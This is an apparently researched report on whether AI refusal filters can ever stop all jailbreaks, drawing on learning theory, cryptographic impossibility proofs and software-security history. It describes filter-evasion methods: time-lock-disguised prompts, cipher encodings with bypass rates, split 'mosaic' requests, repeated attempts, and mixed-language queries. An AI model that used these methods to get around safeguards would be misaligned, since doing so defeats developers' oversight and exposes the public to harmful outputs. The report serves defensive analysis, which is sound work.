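- Because the perceptron changes the weights only after a mistake, each correction adds at most R² to the square of their length. After M mistakes the length is at most R√M.

Both can be true only if Mγ ≤ R√M, which means M ≤ (R/γ)². If R is 1 and the margin is 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. A margin of 0.05 raises the limit to 400, and 0.01 raises it to 10,000. The limit doesn't depend on the number of requests or on how many numbers describe each one.

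How wide the margin is depends on the subject as well as the filter. Anthropic gives examples from biology where there is hardly any margin. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The margin in these theorems is an empty gap, whereas Fable 5's safety margin is full of harmless requests that the filter blocks.

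Developers can still widen the gap between harmful and harmless requests by changing how a filter represents them. A request for help with gambling lies very close to a request for advice on quitting if the filter mainly represents the subject, but much further away if it represents what the user wants to do. Sangfor trains on both harmful and harmless requests about the same subject, which encourages the filter to represent what the user wants.

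### What the guarantee assumes

For mistakes to stop altogether, these theorems need all of the following conditions:

- One of the candidate rules gives the correct verdict on every request.
- The candidate rules have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a margin separates harmful from harmless requests.
- The developer finds out about every mistake.
- The developer labels every mistake correctly.
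- The definition of harm stays the same.
- The model behind the filter stays the same, at least in every way that affects which requests are dangerous.

These conditions all concern the subject matter and the developer. They place no limits on the attackers, who may know the filter and choose every request. Most of the conditions fail in practice, and while some failures only weaken the guarantee of convergence, others remove it.

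### When no rule is perfect

If a security tester and a criminal send identical requests, no rule based only on text can be perfect. Any filter may also be limited in what it can compute, however well it is trained. Ben-David and colleagues point out that in either case the number of mistakes has no finite bound.

The theory then compares the filter with the best rule in the set. Suppose this rule makes k mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues describe a method that makes on average at most

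k + √(2kd) + d

mistakes, where d is the natural logarithm of the number of rules. For 2^30 rules, d is 20.8.

| Mistakes by the best rule | Limit on the filter's average mistakes | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 100 | 185 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 10,666 | 666 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,006,470 | 6,470 |

The filter's extra mistakes make up a shrinking share of the total, so its performance approaches that of the best rule. But if the best rule is wrong on one request in a thousand, the filter will keep making mistakes at about that rate or higher. Unless all the remaining mistakes are false positives, the rate of breaks will not approach zero. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) generalises the Littlestone dimension to find the best achievable limit for each k.

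The perceptron bound weakens in a similar way. Mohri and Rostamizadeh replace (R/γ)² with (R/γ + √L)², where L is the total amount by which the misjudged requests fall short of the margin under the best boundary, measured in multiples of the margin. If R/γ is 10 and L is 25, the limit rises from 100 mistakes to 225. If exceptions keep arriving, both L and the limit keep growing.

These comparisons also require the correct verdict to be fixed before the filter gives its own. Otherwise, they can fail even with only two candidate rules. Suppose one rule blocks everything, the other allows everything, and an adversary who sees the filter's verdict can always make it wrong. The filter is then wrong every time, while one of the two rules is right at least half the time.

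The method avoids this by making its decisions partly random, so nobody can predict its verdicts. This is a problem for a refusal filter because attackers can try again. If the filter lets a harmful request through one time in ten, an attacker needs about ten attempts on average.

### Mistakes that nobody sees or that staff mislabel

The halving algorithm needs the correct verdict after every request. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, study a learner that learns the correct verdict after only one kind of decision. For example, if a spam filter lets a spam message through, the recipient can complain, but if it wrongly sends a message to the spam folder, the recipient may never see it. The name comes from having to taste an apple to find out whether it is good.

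A refusal filter has the same difficulty if its developer learns only about the requests it lets through. Suppose the developer expects a million requests of many kinds. Only one kind is harmless, and the developer doesn't know which. One reasonable strategy is to block each kind until it has appeared 1,000 times, and then let one request of that kind through as a test.

The filter wrongly blocks the harmless kind at most 1,000 times before testing it. At most 1,000 kinds can turn up 1,000 times each, so the tests cause at most 1,000 breaks, which brings the total to at most 2,000 mistakes. Testing sooner would block fewer harmless requests but cause more breaks. With full information, the filter would have made only one mistake.

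For 100 million requests, the same strategy with a threshold of 10,000 makes at most 20,000 mistakes. The number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of requests, so the mistake rate still falls towards zero, from at most 0.2% to at most 0.02%. Raman, Subedi and colleagues show in *Apple Tasting* (2023) that this square-root growth occurs only with one-sided information. When the learner sees every correct verdict and one rule is perfect, the number of mistakes either has a fixed limit or grows in proportion to the number of requests.

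An AI developer's staff can read a blocked request and judge whether it was harmless without letting the model answer it. But they may not hear about attacks that succeed, because someone who gets a forbidden answer usually has a reason to keep quiet, whereas a recipient of spam has a reason to complain. If the developer never notices a break, the same attack can succeed indefinitely, and none of these bounds applies.

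Ming and colleagues report that they learn about gaps in what their filter counts as harmful mainly from customers. A bank, for example, noticed that the filter allowed requests for help with gambling. Their system also looks for groups of conversations unlike anything in the training data, but staff review a group only once it has at least 30 conversations. A rare kind of misuse could stay below that number for a long time.

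Chase and Mehalel's results also give a reason to check blocked requests at random. Suppose a filter receives a million requests, gets feedback only on those it lets through, and the best available rule makes 1,000 mistakes. For classes of rules that are hard to learn in this setting, a filter that decides partly at random makes on the order of 2,000 mistakes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A filter that follows a fixed procedure can make more than 30,000, because an adversary can predict which requests it will never test. A developer could get some of the same benefit by sending a random sample of blocked requests to reviewers.

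Wrong labels do little damage if the errors are random. Ben-David and colleagues assume that one rule is correct but each label has some chance of being wrong. With 2^30 candidate rules, their method makes on average at most 52 real mistakes if 10% of the labels are wrong, and at most 155 if 25% are. The filter can therefore become far more accurate than the people or models that label its training data.

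Consistent errors are much worse. If reviewers always mark the same kind of attack as harmless, the filter will learn to let it through, and more data will only reinforce the error. The self-training filter that Piet and colleagues tested had this weakness with new kinds of attack.

### When the target moves

Piet and colleagues also explicitly assume that the correct label for a request never changes and that the model behind the filter stays the same. These assumptions were reasonable for a ten-month experiment, but companies regularly violate both. For example, Sangfor added new harmful subjects to its filter, and Anthropic revised its rules for Fable in August and September 2026.

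A new model can change the correct verdict on a request even if the written rules stay the same. A request that is safe to pass to a weaker model may be too dangerous to pass to Fable 5, and each later version of Fable could have changed which requests are safe again.

The halving algorithm can't handle such changes by itself, because it permanently discards every rule that disagrees with an earlier verdict. After the definition of harm changes, the new correct rule may be one it has already discarded. The developer then has to start again with the full set. With 2^30 rules and four changes a year, the filter could make up to 120 mistakes a year for as long as the changes continue.

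Small revisions can cause far fewer mistakes. If the developer knows that the new rule is one of the 1,024 closest to the old one, it can restart with only those, and the filter will make at most ten mistakes after each change. This works only if the filter had found the old rule before the change and the developer knows when the definition changed. A company that rewrites its own rules knows the date, but it may not learn that a new model has made an old request dangerous until someone has used that request.

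## Is there a proof that some jailbreak always remains?

Six researchers proved in 2025 that a model can exist for which no filter with far less computing power than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They assumed that certain well-studied puzzles have no quick solution. They didn't show that any chatbot in use is such a model.

The mistake bounds in the previous section assumed that one of the filter's candidate rules is right about every request. In the situation these researchers describe, every rule that the filter has time to apply misjudges at least one request.

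### A puzzle that takes time to solve

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gave the first version of the proof. Shafi Goldwasser, one of its six authors, had defined semantic security with Silvio Micali four decades earlier. A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), added experiments.

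The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. The maker can lock a message in the puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long, predictable computation to recover it. In the best-known version, the maker multiplies two secret primes, and the solver repeatedly squares a starting number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product.

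The product of the primes 7 and 11 is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings modulo 77 give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. These squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. The maker, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut by using Euler's theorem to replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16.

The shortcut saves far more work with large numbers. If the product has 2,048 bits, the maker needs roughly 3,000 multiplications, whether the solver has to do a million squarings or a trillion. Each squaring starts from the result of the one before, so extra processors barely help the solver. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers have no other shortcut, so the theorem needs an assumption. A large quantum computer could find the primes, but researchers have built other time-lock puzzles that are meant to resist quantum computers.

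### The theorem on prompt filters

Suppose honest users' prompts are varied enough that nobody can predict them. According to the theorem, there is then a model, and a way of writing disguised prompts for it, with these properties:

- Given a disguised prompt, the model answers the harmful request hidden inside.
- Given an honest user's prompt, the model almost always behaves normally.
- No filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell the disguised prompts from the honest ones.

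Any fast filter that accepts nearly all honest prompts must therefore accept nearly all the disguised ones too.

The proof constructs both the prompts and the model:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle and processes the result until it looks like a string of random bits.
2. A program that imitates honest users writes a prompt by choosing at random among likely next words. The attacker lets the locked string make these choices. The finished prompt might ask for a poem.
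3. To notice anything odd, the filter would have to tell the locked string from true randomness. It can't do that without making progress on the puzzle, and it doesn't have time.
4. The model works backwards from the wording to the choices that produced it, recovers the string, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

Ordinary chatbots don't do the fourth step, so the construction doesn't work against them. For the proof, Ball and colleagues built a model that does, and they concede that its behaviour may seem contrived. The construction protects the attacker from the filter in the way that semantic security protects an honest letter writer from a codebreaker.

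*Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), the notes from a class Gluch taught at MIT, explains how much weaker than the model the filter has to be for the theorem to apply. If the model can take t steps one after another, the theorem covers filters limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if ε is one half and the model takes a trillion steps, the theorem covers filters that take up to about a million. It wouldn't apply to a filter that takes 100 billion steps, a tenth as many as the model.

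Ball and colleagues argue that real filters are much weaker than the models they protect. Their example is Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. But a filter can be much smaller than its model and still be too large for the proof to apply.

The 2025 version also has theorems about stronger filters. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model publishes a key that attackers can use, the filter fails even when it has more time than the model, as long as it can't break standard cryptography. These results require a model that cooperates with attackers, perhaps because somebody has tampered with it. Another theorem shows that when a filter rewrites suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them, a hidden request can survive if a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in text) would survive the same edits.

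### Filters that read the answer

An output filter sees the model's answer as well as the prompt, but Ball and colleagues prove that it can fail too, even if it runs for longer than the model. For any harmless model, they construct a second model whose answers have harmful consequences, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this theorem in a more general cryptographic framework.

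The theorem requires a harm that can be detected only with far more computing than the filter can do. Ball and colleagues describe a cost-cutting business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. Readers may not notice the problem until a company carries out the plan.

Refusal filters are mostly meant to stop answers that the user wants to be able to read, such as instructions for a weapon, and a filter may be able to read them too. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore much less worrying for plainly written instructions than its general wording suggests.

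### Codes and harmless pieces

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already argued that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. Part of their argument concerns requests and answers that contain computer programs. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a permitted way. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but point out that detecting malicious software is very hard in practice too.

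Their second argument works even for short texts. Suppose a model can give only four answers, A, B, C and D, and D is forbidden. If a user has told the model to swap A and D, an answer of A means D. A filter with no information about the swap can't safely allow A. The user could equally have swapped D with B or C, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

This requires a model that can apply the user's code accurately and a filter that doesn't know the code. Users normally have to explain their code in the prompt, so a filter that reads the request and the answer together might find it. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover such filters. Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers are among them. Ball and colleagues' output theorem needs no shared code, because anyone who uses enough computing time can unlock the hidden content.

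Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them. For example, a malicious program may consist of functions that are all common in legitimate software. Splitting a request this way can defeat a filter of any strength if the filter judges each conversation separately, whereas time-lock puzzles defeat only weak filters.

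In the most extreme case, the filter allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", and the user extracts a forbidden text one bit at a time. At 8 bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions, and the model would have to compose the same page every time. A filter that reads prompts might also refuse the user's instructions.

Splitting a request is more practical with larger pieces, but the user must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who could assemble the answer from single letters would already know it. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely partly on restricting access and monitoring users. Monitoring could help against split requests because it can cover a person's separate conversations.

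### What the proofs leave open

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented Ball and colleagues' result as proof that attackers can always get through. Gluch is more careful in lecture notes, pointing out that the theorem doesn't show "that an arbitrary deployed LLM" can already be jailbroken, because the proof builds a new model around an existing one.

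Disguised prompts take little computation to make for that new model, but the theorem doesn't show how to find one for a real chatbot or how hard that would be. It rules out an external filter that uses little computation and is guaranteed to stop breaks in whatever model developers attach it to. Breaks could still become very rare or very hard to find.

The theorem also doesn't rule out refusal by the model itself. The constructed model answers a hidden request as the original model would answer the same request written in plain words. If the original would refuse, the constructed model refuses too.

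The theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's probes. Once a model has unlocked a hidden request, it presumably represents the request somewhere in that activity, where a probe might detect it. The argument that an outside filter runs out of time therefore doesn't apply to probes, though nobody has proved that a probe would succeed.

The theorem also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Gluch and colleagues note that such a filter would be as hard to make trustworthy as the model, and that developers who did trust it could use it as the chatbot. Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources put into safety must match or exceed those put into capability. That goes further than their proof, which shows that much weaker filters can fail. The proof doesn't show that every real model needs an equally powerful filter, or that such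 a filter would be enough for any model.

Real models can, however, do something like the fourth step of the proof, because they can decode simple ciphers. Ball and colleagues tested two small filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts in their original form and 88% in the most effective encoding. ShieldGemma, a Google filter, let through 79% and 92%. These rates measure only how many prompts got past the filter. For a jailbreak to succeed, the model would also have to decode the prompt and answer it.

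In October 2025 another group, led by Jaiden Fairoze, used simple encodings to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots, including Gemini and Grok. "We didn't really use any actual cryptography," Fairoze told Quanta. No proof guarantees that these encodings will get past a filter, so a developer can train one to recognise them.

### Broader claims from 2026

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, reaches a broader conclusion with an argument based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. When a journal published the paper in 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, announced that the paper proved that no finite set of guardrails could withstand every adversarial prompt.

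The proof doesn't support that conclusion. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". For large enough n, such statements are true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but no checker can prove any of them. But a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a filter that refused everything would stop every harmful prompt, even though the statements would still be unprovable.

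Vassilev's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the proof, is to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford, which is convergence in the economic sense.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower result about defences that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. If such a defence leaves safe prompts alone and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it cannot make every prompt safe. They checked the proof with the software Lean.

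Suppose prompts have danger scores that vary continuously, and only prompts scoring below 0.5 are safe. The defence must leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it can't suddenly change its behaviour, it must also leave a prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt is unsafe. One borderline prompt would hardly matter, but if danger rises steeply enough beyond the boundary, a whole region of unsafe prompts gets through.

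This result does not apply to a refusal filter, because a filter changes its behaviour suddenly, allowing one prompt and blocking another that is nearly the same. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters and changes to the model's training.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that training usually makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. If training cuts the chance of a harmful answer from one in ten to one in a million, an attacker who can repeat the request will still succeed after about a million attempts on average. Training a model to refuse may therefore never stop breaks altogether, but it can greatly increase the number of attempts they take.

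Dutt and colleagues also tested several models behind filters, increasing the number of queries a filter could make before choosing an answer. The rate of harmful answers fell as the filters made more queries, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. But they identified harmful answers by keywords, which can mistake a warning for harmful advice, so some of the remaining answers counted as harmful may have been harmless. A plateau in one experiment also can't show that a better filter would level off at the same rate.

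### What a disguise costs the attacker

An attacker who gets a disguised request past a filter still needs a good answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

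This loss of ability, sometimes called the jailbreak tax, could protect the public even when a filter fails. But the large difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that damage the answers less.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models lose less ability when jailbroken. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91% on school mathematics problems, and larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 didn't lose less than smaller ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic's stronger models did lose less. They tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

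The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. The 91% loss came from an attack in which another AI model rewrites the question, possibly changing its meaning. Zhu and colleagues put each question into a fixed template, so a model that could decode the disguised question recovered the original. Stronger models could also decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

Zhu and colleagues then compared how much each attack reduced the models' ability with how often it got past Anthropic's classifier for biological misuse. They used 25 harmful requests and three Claude models.

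| Attack | Requests that got past the classifier | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Less than 5% |
| The next best, which used a false pretext | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Close to none | Varied widely |

The ciphers got past the classifier only by making the answers much worse, which is the trade-off defenders hope for. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, largely avoids this trade-off. It adds text that misleads the classifier but leaves the question readable, so the model has nothing to decode. Versions of this text that misled the classifier more thoroughly didn't reduce the model's ability any further.

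The strongest attack in the comparison therefore exploited the classifier's mistakes, rather than hiding a request behind a computation that the filter didn't have the resources to run. The impossibility theorems don't show that developers can never correct those mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe. Their tests used harmless questions and only Claude models, so performance losses on dangerous work could be different. Losses were larger on questions that needed reasoning, averaging 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a task that Opus 4.6 had to do by itself, a selection of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%. A disguise may therefore reduce the model's usefulness only a little for an attacker who wants a few facts,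 but much more for one who wants it to do a whole project.

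## How is a filter unlike a code table, and is there a closer precedent?

A nomenclator hides a message from everyone who lacks the table, while a refusal filter screens messages from strangers. They therefore fail in different ways, and computer security offers closer precedents for filters. Strict blocklists are most like the virus lists in antivirus software, which kept growing. Trained filters are more like ordinary software, where years of patching have slowly made flaws rarer in some programs.

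### What a jailbreaker can do that a codebreaker couldn't

| | Code table | Refusal filter |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The table is the key, so its owner must hide all of it | Anyone with an account can test the filter |
| Method of attack | Codebreakers mostly read intercepted letters | Jailbreakers send requests and see what gets through |
| After a success | The codebreaker keeps quiet | The jailbreaker often reports or publishes it |
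| What a break exposes | Old and new letters in the same table | Answers obtained before the fix |
| What a fix does | A new table protects future letters once every user has a copy | An update blocks the technique for every user at once |

The attacker's biggest gain is the ability to send queries. A codebreaker in Venice couldn't ask a Spanish secretary to encipher a sentence of his choice, but a jailbreaker can try a hundred versions of a request and keep the one that works. A good modern cipher stays secure even when the attacker chooses the messages, as in the game that defines semantic security, because its security depends on a key that the answers don't reveal. A filter has no such key, and each verdict gives the attacker a little information about where the boundary lies. The developer can only limit how many verdicts each account gets.

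Most of the other differences favour the developer. Philip II went on using a broken table because the papal codebreakers kept quiet, whereas a published jailbreak alerts the developer as well as copycats. A codebreaker who solves a table can also read old letters written with it, as Bazeries did after two centuries. A jailbreaker has no similar backlog to read once a technique stops working, so each fix remains useful, although nobody can take back answers the model has already given.

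### When the attacker writes the code

In some jailbreaks the roles are reversed, because the attacker disguises a request and the filter has to decipher it. The attacker then corresponds to the envoy, the model to the court that receives the letter, and the filter to the codebreaker who intercepts it.

If the jailbreaker is compared to an envoy writing in cipher and the filter to a codebreaker, the history should encourage developers, because codebreakers repeatedly beat nomenclators. An envoy and his court could agree on a table in advance, but a jailbreaker normally has to use a disguise the model already knows or explain a new one where the filter can read it too. If the developer accepts the false positives, the filter can also refuse anything it can't interpret, as a post office might hold back every letter in cipher.

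But a filter works under conditions that would have defeated Scovell. He had most of a year to work on dozens of dispatches encoded with the same table, with plain French next to the numbers. A filter must decide within moments, perhaps from a single message, and the attacker can change the disguise for the next one. The impossibility theorems rely on this shortage of time.

The filter's training may also have gaps between the cases it covers. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, give an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The model refused a question about breaking into a car when the exchange was entirely in English or entirely in Japanese, but answered when the exchange mixed the two. They suggest that the safety training had included examples in each language but none that mixed them.

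### Tables generalised too

Filters and code tables can both handle material that nobody has listed. The retrained classifier in RapidResponseBench stopped many attacks it had not been trained on. With a code table, a clerk could spell out any missing name using the cipher alphabet, and the number for EN in the toy table would work in any word that contained those letters. Homophones and nulls disrupted the frequencies in future messages too, and scrambling the numbers protected every entry at once.

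The main difference between a filter and a code table is how each acquires a general rule. Somebody had to invent homophones, and adding Naples to a word list did nothing to protect Genoa. Training can extract a rule from examples without anyone stating it, so a developer who adds entries to a filter may also get some general protection. That rule may be wrong, as when Sangfor's filter treated most role-play as harmful, whereas a designer who added homophones knew their purpose.

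Attackers' methods generalise too. Viète could try his method of finding vowels on any table that spelled out words, and a jailbreaker can use the same disguise for almost any request. A filter therefore has to generalise to new disguises faster than attackers can invent them.

### Can anyone define a harmful request?

Cryptographers were able to stop patching their systems after each break partly because definitions such as semantic security specified exactly what counted as a break. There is no such definition for harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful depends on who is asking, what they will do with the answer and what they could easily find elsewhere.

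A developer can define part of the problem exactly by choosing eight forbidden questions and a grading scheme, as Anthropic did for its testers. The developer can then count breaks, but a filter that is perfect on those eight questions may still fail on a ninth.

Williams-King and colleagues would like AI systems to come with proofs that their actions are harmless, but they acknowledge that such proofs would have to cover things that are hard to formalise, such as human intentions. In one approach they discuss, the system tracks its uncertainty about what counts as harm and estimates an upper limit on the probability of causing it. The system could then act cautiously whenever that limit was too high. This is weaker than a cryptographer's guarantee, because the estimate is only as good as the system's model of what people consider harmful.

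### Antivirus lists and "enumerating badness"

People who tried to detect computer viruses ran into the same difficulty forty years ago. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a version of itself. He pointed out that a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, fits this definition when it compiles a new version of itself. To detect viruses by their behaviour, someone therefore had to define which uses of a computer were legitimate.

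Cohen also proved that no detector can be right about every program. For any detector, an opponent can write a program that runs the detector on its own code, then spreads if it is classed as harmless and infects nothing if it is classed as a virus, so the detector is wrong about that program whichever verdict it gives.

The proof rules out a perfect detector but not a useful one. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "Impossible doesn't mean hopeless," and Cohen himself suggested accepting both false positives and false negatives to catch a large number of viruses.

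Cohen's examples of particular viruses are more relevant to a blocklist than his proof. One virus puts the line 1234567 at the top of each program it infects, so a simple check for that line stops it. An attacker who learns of the check can get past it by changing the line to 123456. Another virus inserts random, useless statements each time it copies itself, so a list of exact copies would never be complete. Cohen considered raising an alarm when a program did something unusual too often, but an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. He thought that viruses and defences would keep evolving, with no clear outcome except in the simplest cases.

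In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, the firewall designer Marcus Ranum (2005) mocked "enumerating badness", the practice of listing known threats. He noted that a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while he had only about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer. Industry analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new threats appeared every month. Ranum proposed listing the 30 good programs and blocking everything else, a policy known as default deny. He had once persuaded a client with a banking website to accept only web addresses on a complete list of valid ones, and he reported that the site had held up well. This is one consultant's account of his own advice, but a list of 30 is simpler to maintain than a list of 75,000.

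If antivirus history is a guide, a strict blocklist will keep growing for as long as attackers can easily vary what they send. Ranum's solution would work for some chatbots. The bank in the earlier example could have its chatbot answer questions on 30 approved topics and refuse everything else. But the harmless uses of a general-purpose chatbot are far too varied to list. Ranum's argument for listing the good programs was that bad ones outnumbered them 2,500 to 1, and it doesn't hold here because most requests to a chatbot are harmless.

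### Do software flaws run out?

Ranum was also scornful of "penetrate and patch", the practice of finding a flaw, fixing it and looking for the next one. If this worked, he argued, Microsoft's browser Internet Explorer would have run out of flaws by then, after ten years of two or three a month. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had already looked for evidence that patching made software better. His data couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years.

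Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each to the version that introduced it. About 62% were already present in the first version they studied, which is less surprising given that 61% of the code in the last version hadn't changed since the first. People reported 58 flaws in this original code during the first half of the study and 28 during the second.

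Patching therefore did seem to be reducing the number of original flaws left to find, but slowly. It took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of them. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model in which the expected rate of discovery fell from one flaw every 20 days to one every 42. The model also implied that searchers had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 40. The other six models they tried didn't fit the data well enough to use.

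Like most counts of jailbreaks, the study has no record of how hard people were looking, so reports would also fall if searchers lost interest. The trend did continue in later data. Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD until 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* The number of known flaws per line of code generally fell in both, although the newest versions may look better than they are because people have had less time to examine them. Developers were removing old flaws but also adding new ones, and newly written code wasn't reliably safer than older code had been.

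In 2026 AI models made searching for software flaws much cheaper. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's model found a flaw in OpenBSD code dating from 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's data begin. An attacker could have used it to crash machines over the network. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The earlier decline in reports was evidently due in part to the limits of the tools people had. A fall in jailbreaks could be just as temporary if attackers get better tools.

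Firefox's developers drew a much more hopeful conclusion. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that the new version of the browser fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. "The defects are finite," it says, and developers will soon be able to find them all. Until then, Mozilla had considered zero flaws unrealistic and had tried only to make attacks so expensive that hardly anyone could afford them. In this report's terms, its goal moved from economic convergence to the strongest kind, where breaks stop altogether.

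Mozilla's first reason is that people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could understand it, and the model found nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Its second is that attackers used to have an advantage because they needed only one flaw and could spend months looking for it, which matters less if defenders can search everything cheaply. Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders, as long as they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

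Firefox's supply of undiscovered flaws hadn't run out by November. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI had sent Mozilla the flaws with suggested fixes. This doesn't refute Mozilla, which had said its work wasn't finished, and some of the flaws may be in code written since April. Mozilla's own counts don't show whether the flaws are running out either. Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) reports that many recent releases have contained more security fixes, but also that Mozilla has begun to publish a separate notice for each memory flaw found internally instead of grouping them.

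If trained filters behave like OpenBSD, breaks will become rarer over several years, provided that developers leave most of the system alone. But developers keep changing much of it. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and a new model may be able to interpret disguised requests that the previous one couldn't. Filters also lack two things that help software developers finish. Firefox has a limited amount of code at any moment, but people can word a request in unlimited ways. Software tools can also confirm that a program has misused its memory, whereas somebody has to judge whether an answer was harmful.

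Filters do have one advantage over browsers, because a developer who runs a filter on its own servers can update it for everyone at once without publishing the change. Mozilla's fixes become public before all users have installed them, and attackers can study a fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

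### Replacing the design

Programmers have also dealt with some kinds of flaw by removing what made them possible. One example is database injection. Suppose a website asks for a visitor's surname and pastes it between two apostrophes in a database command. If the visitor is called O'Brien, the apostrophe in the name ends the quotation early, and the database treats "Brien" as part of the command. Attackers can use the same flaw to run their own commands.

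The programmer could block surnames with apostrophes, but this would reject real names like O'Brien, and attackers might find a way to do without the apostrophe. With a parameterised query, the website instead sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the surname separately. The database parses the command before it receives the surname, so nothing in the surname can change the command. The programmer no longer needs a list of dangerous characters, but the protection is lost wherever someone goes back to pasting text into commands.

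Memory errors have been harder to get rid of. A program written in C can write past the end of a list and overwrite whatever is stored next to it, and attackers use such errors to take control of computers. Williams-King and colleagues estimate that these errors account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year, despite decades of attempts to contain them. Languages such as Rust prevent most of them by rejecting unsafe code before it runs.

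Google has increasingly used Rust for Android, its phone operating system. According to The Hacker News (2025), memory flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that in 2025 memory flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Google found about a thousand times fewer memory flaws per line of code in Rust than in C and C++. People have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code, but this could hardly explain such a large difference. Of the precedents, this is the best evidence that a whole class of breaks can nearly disappear.

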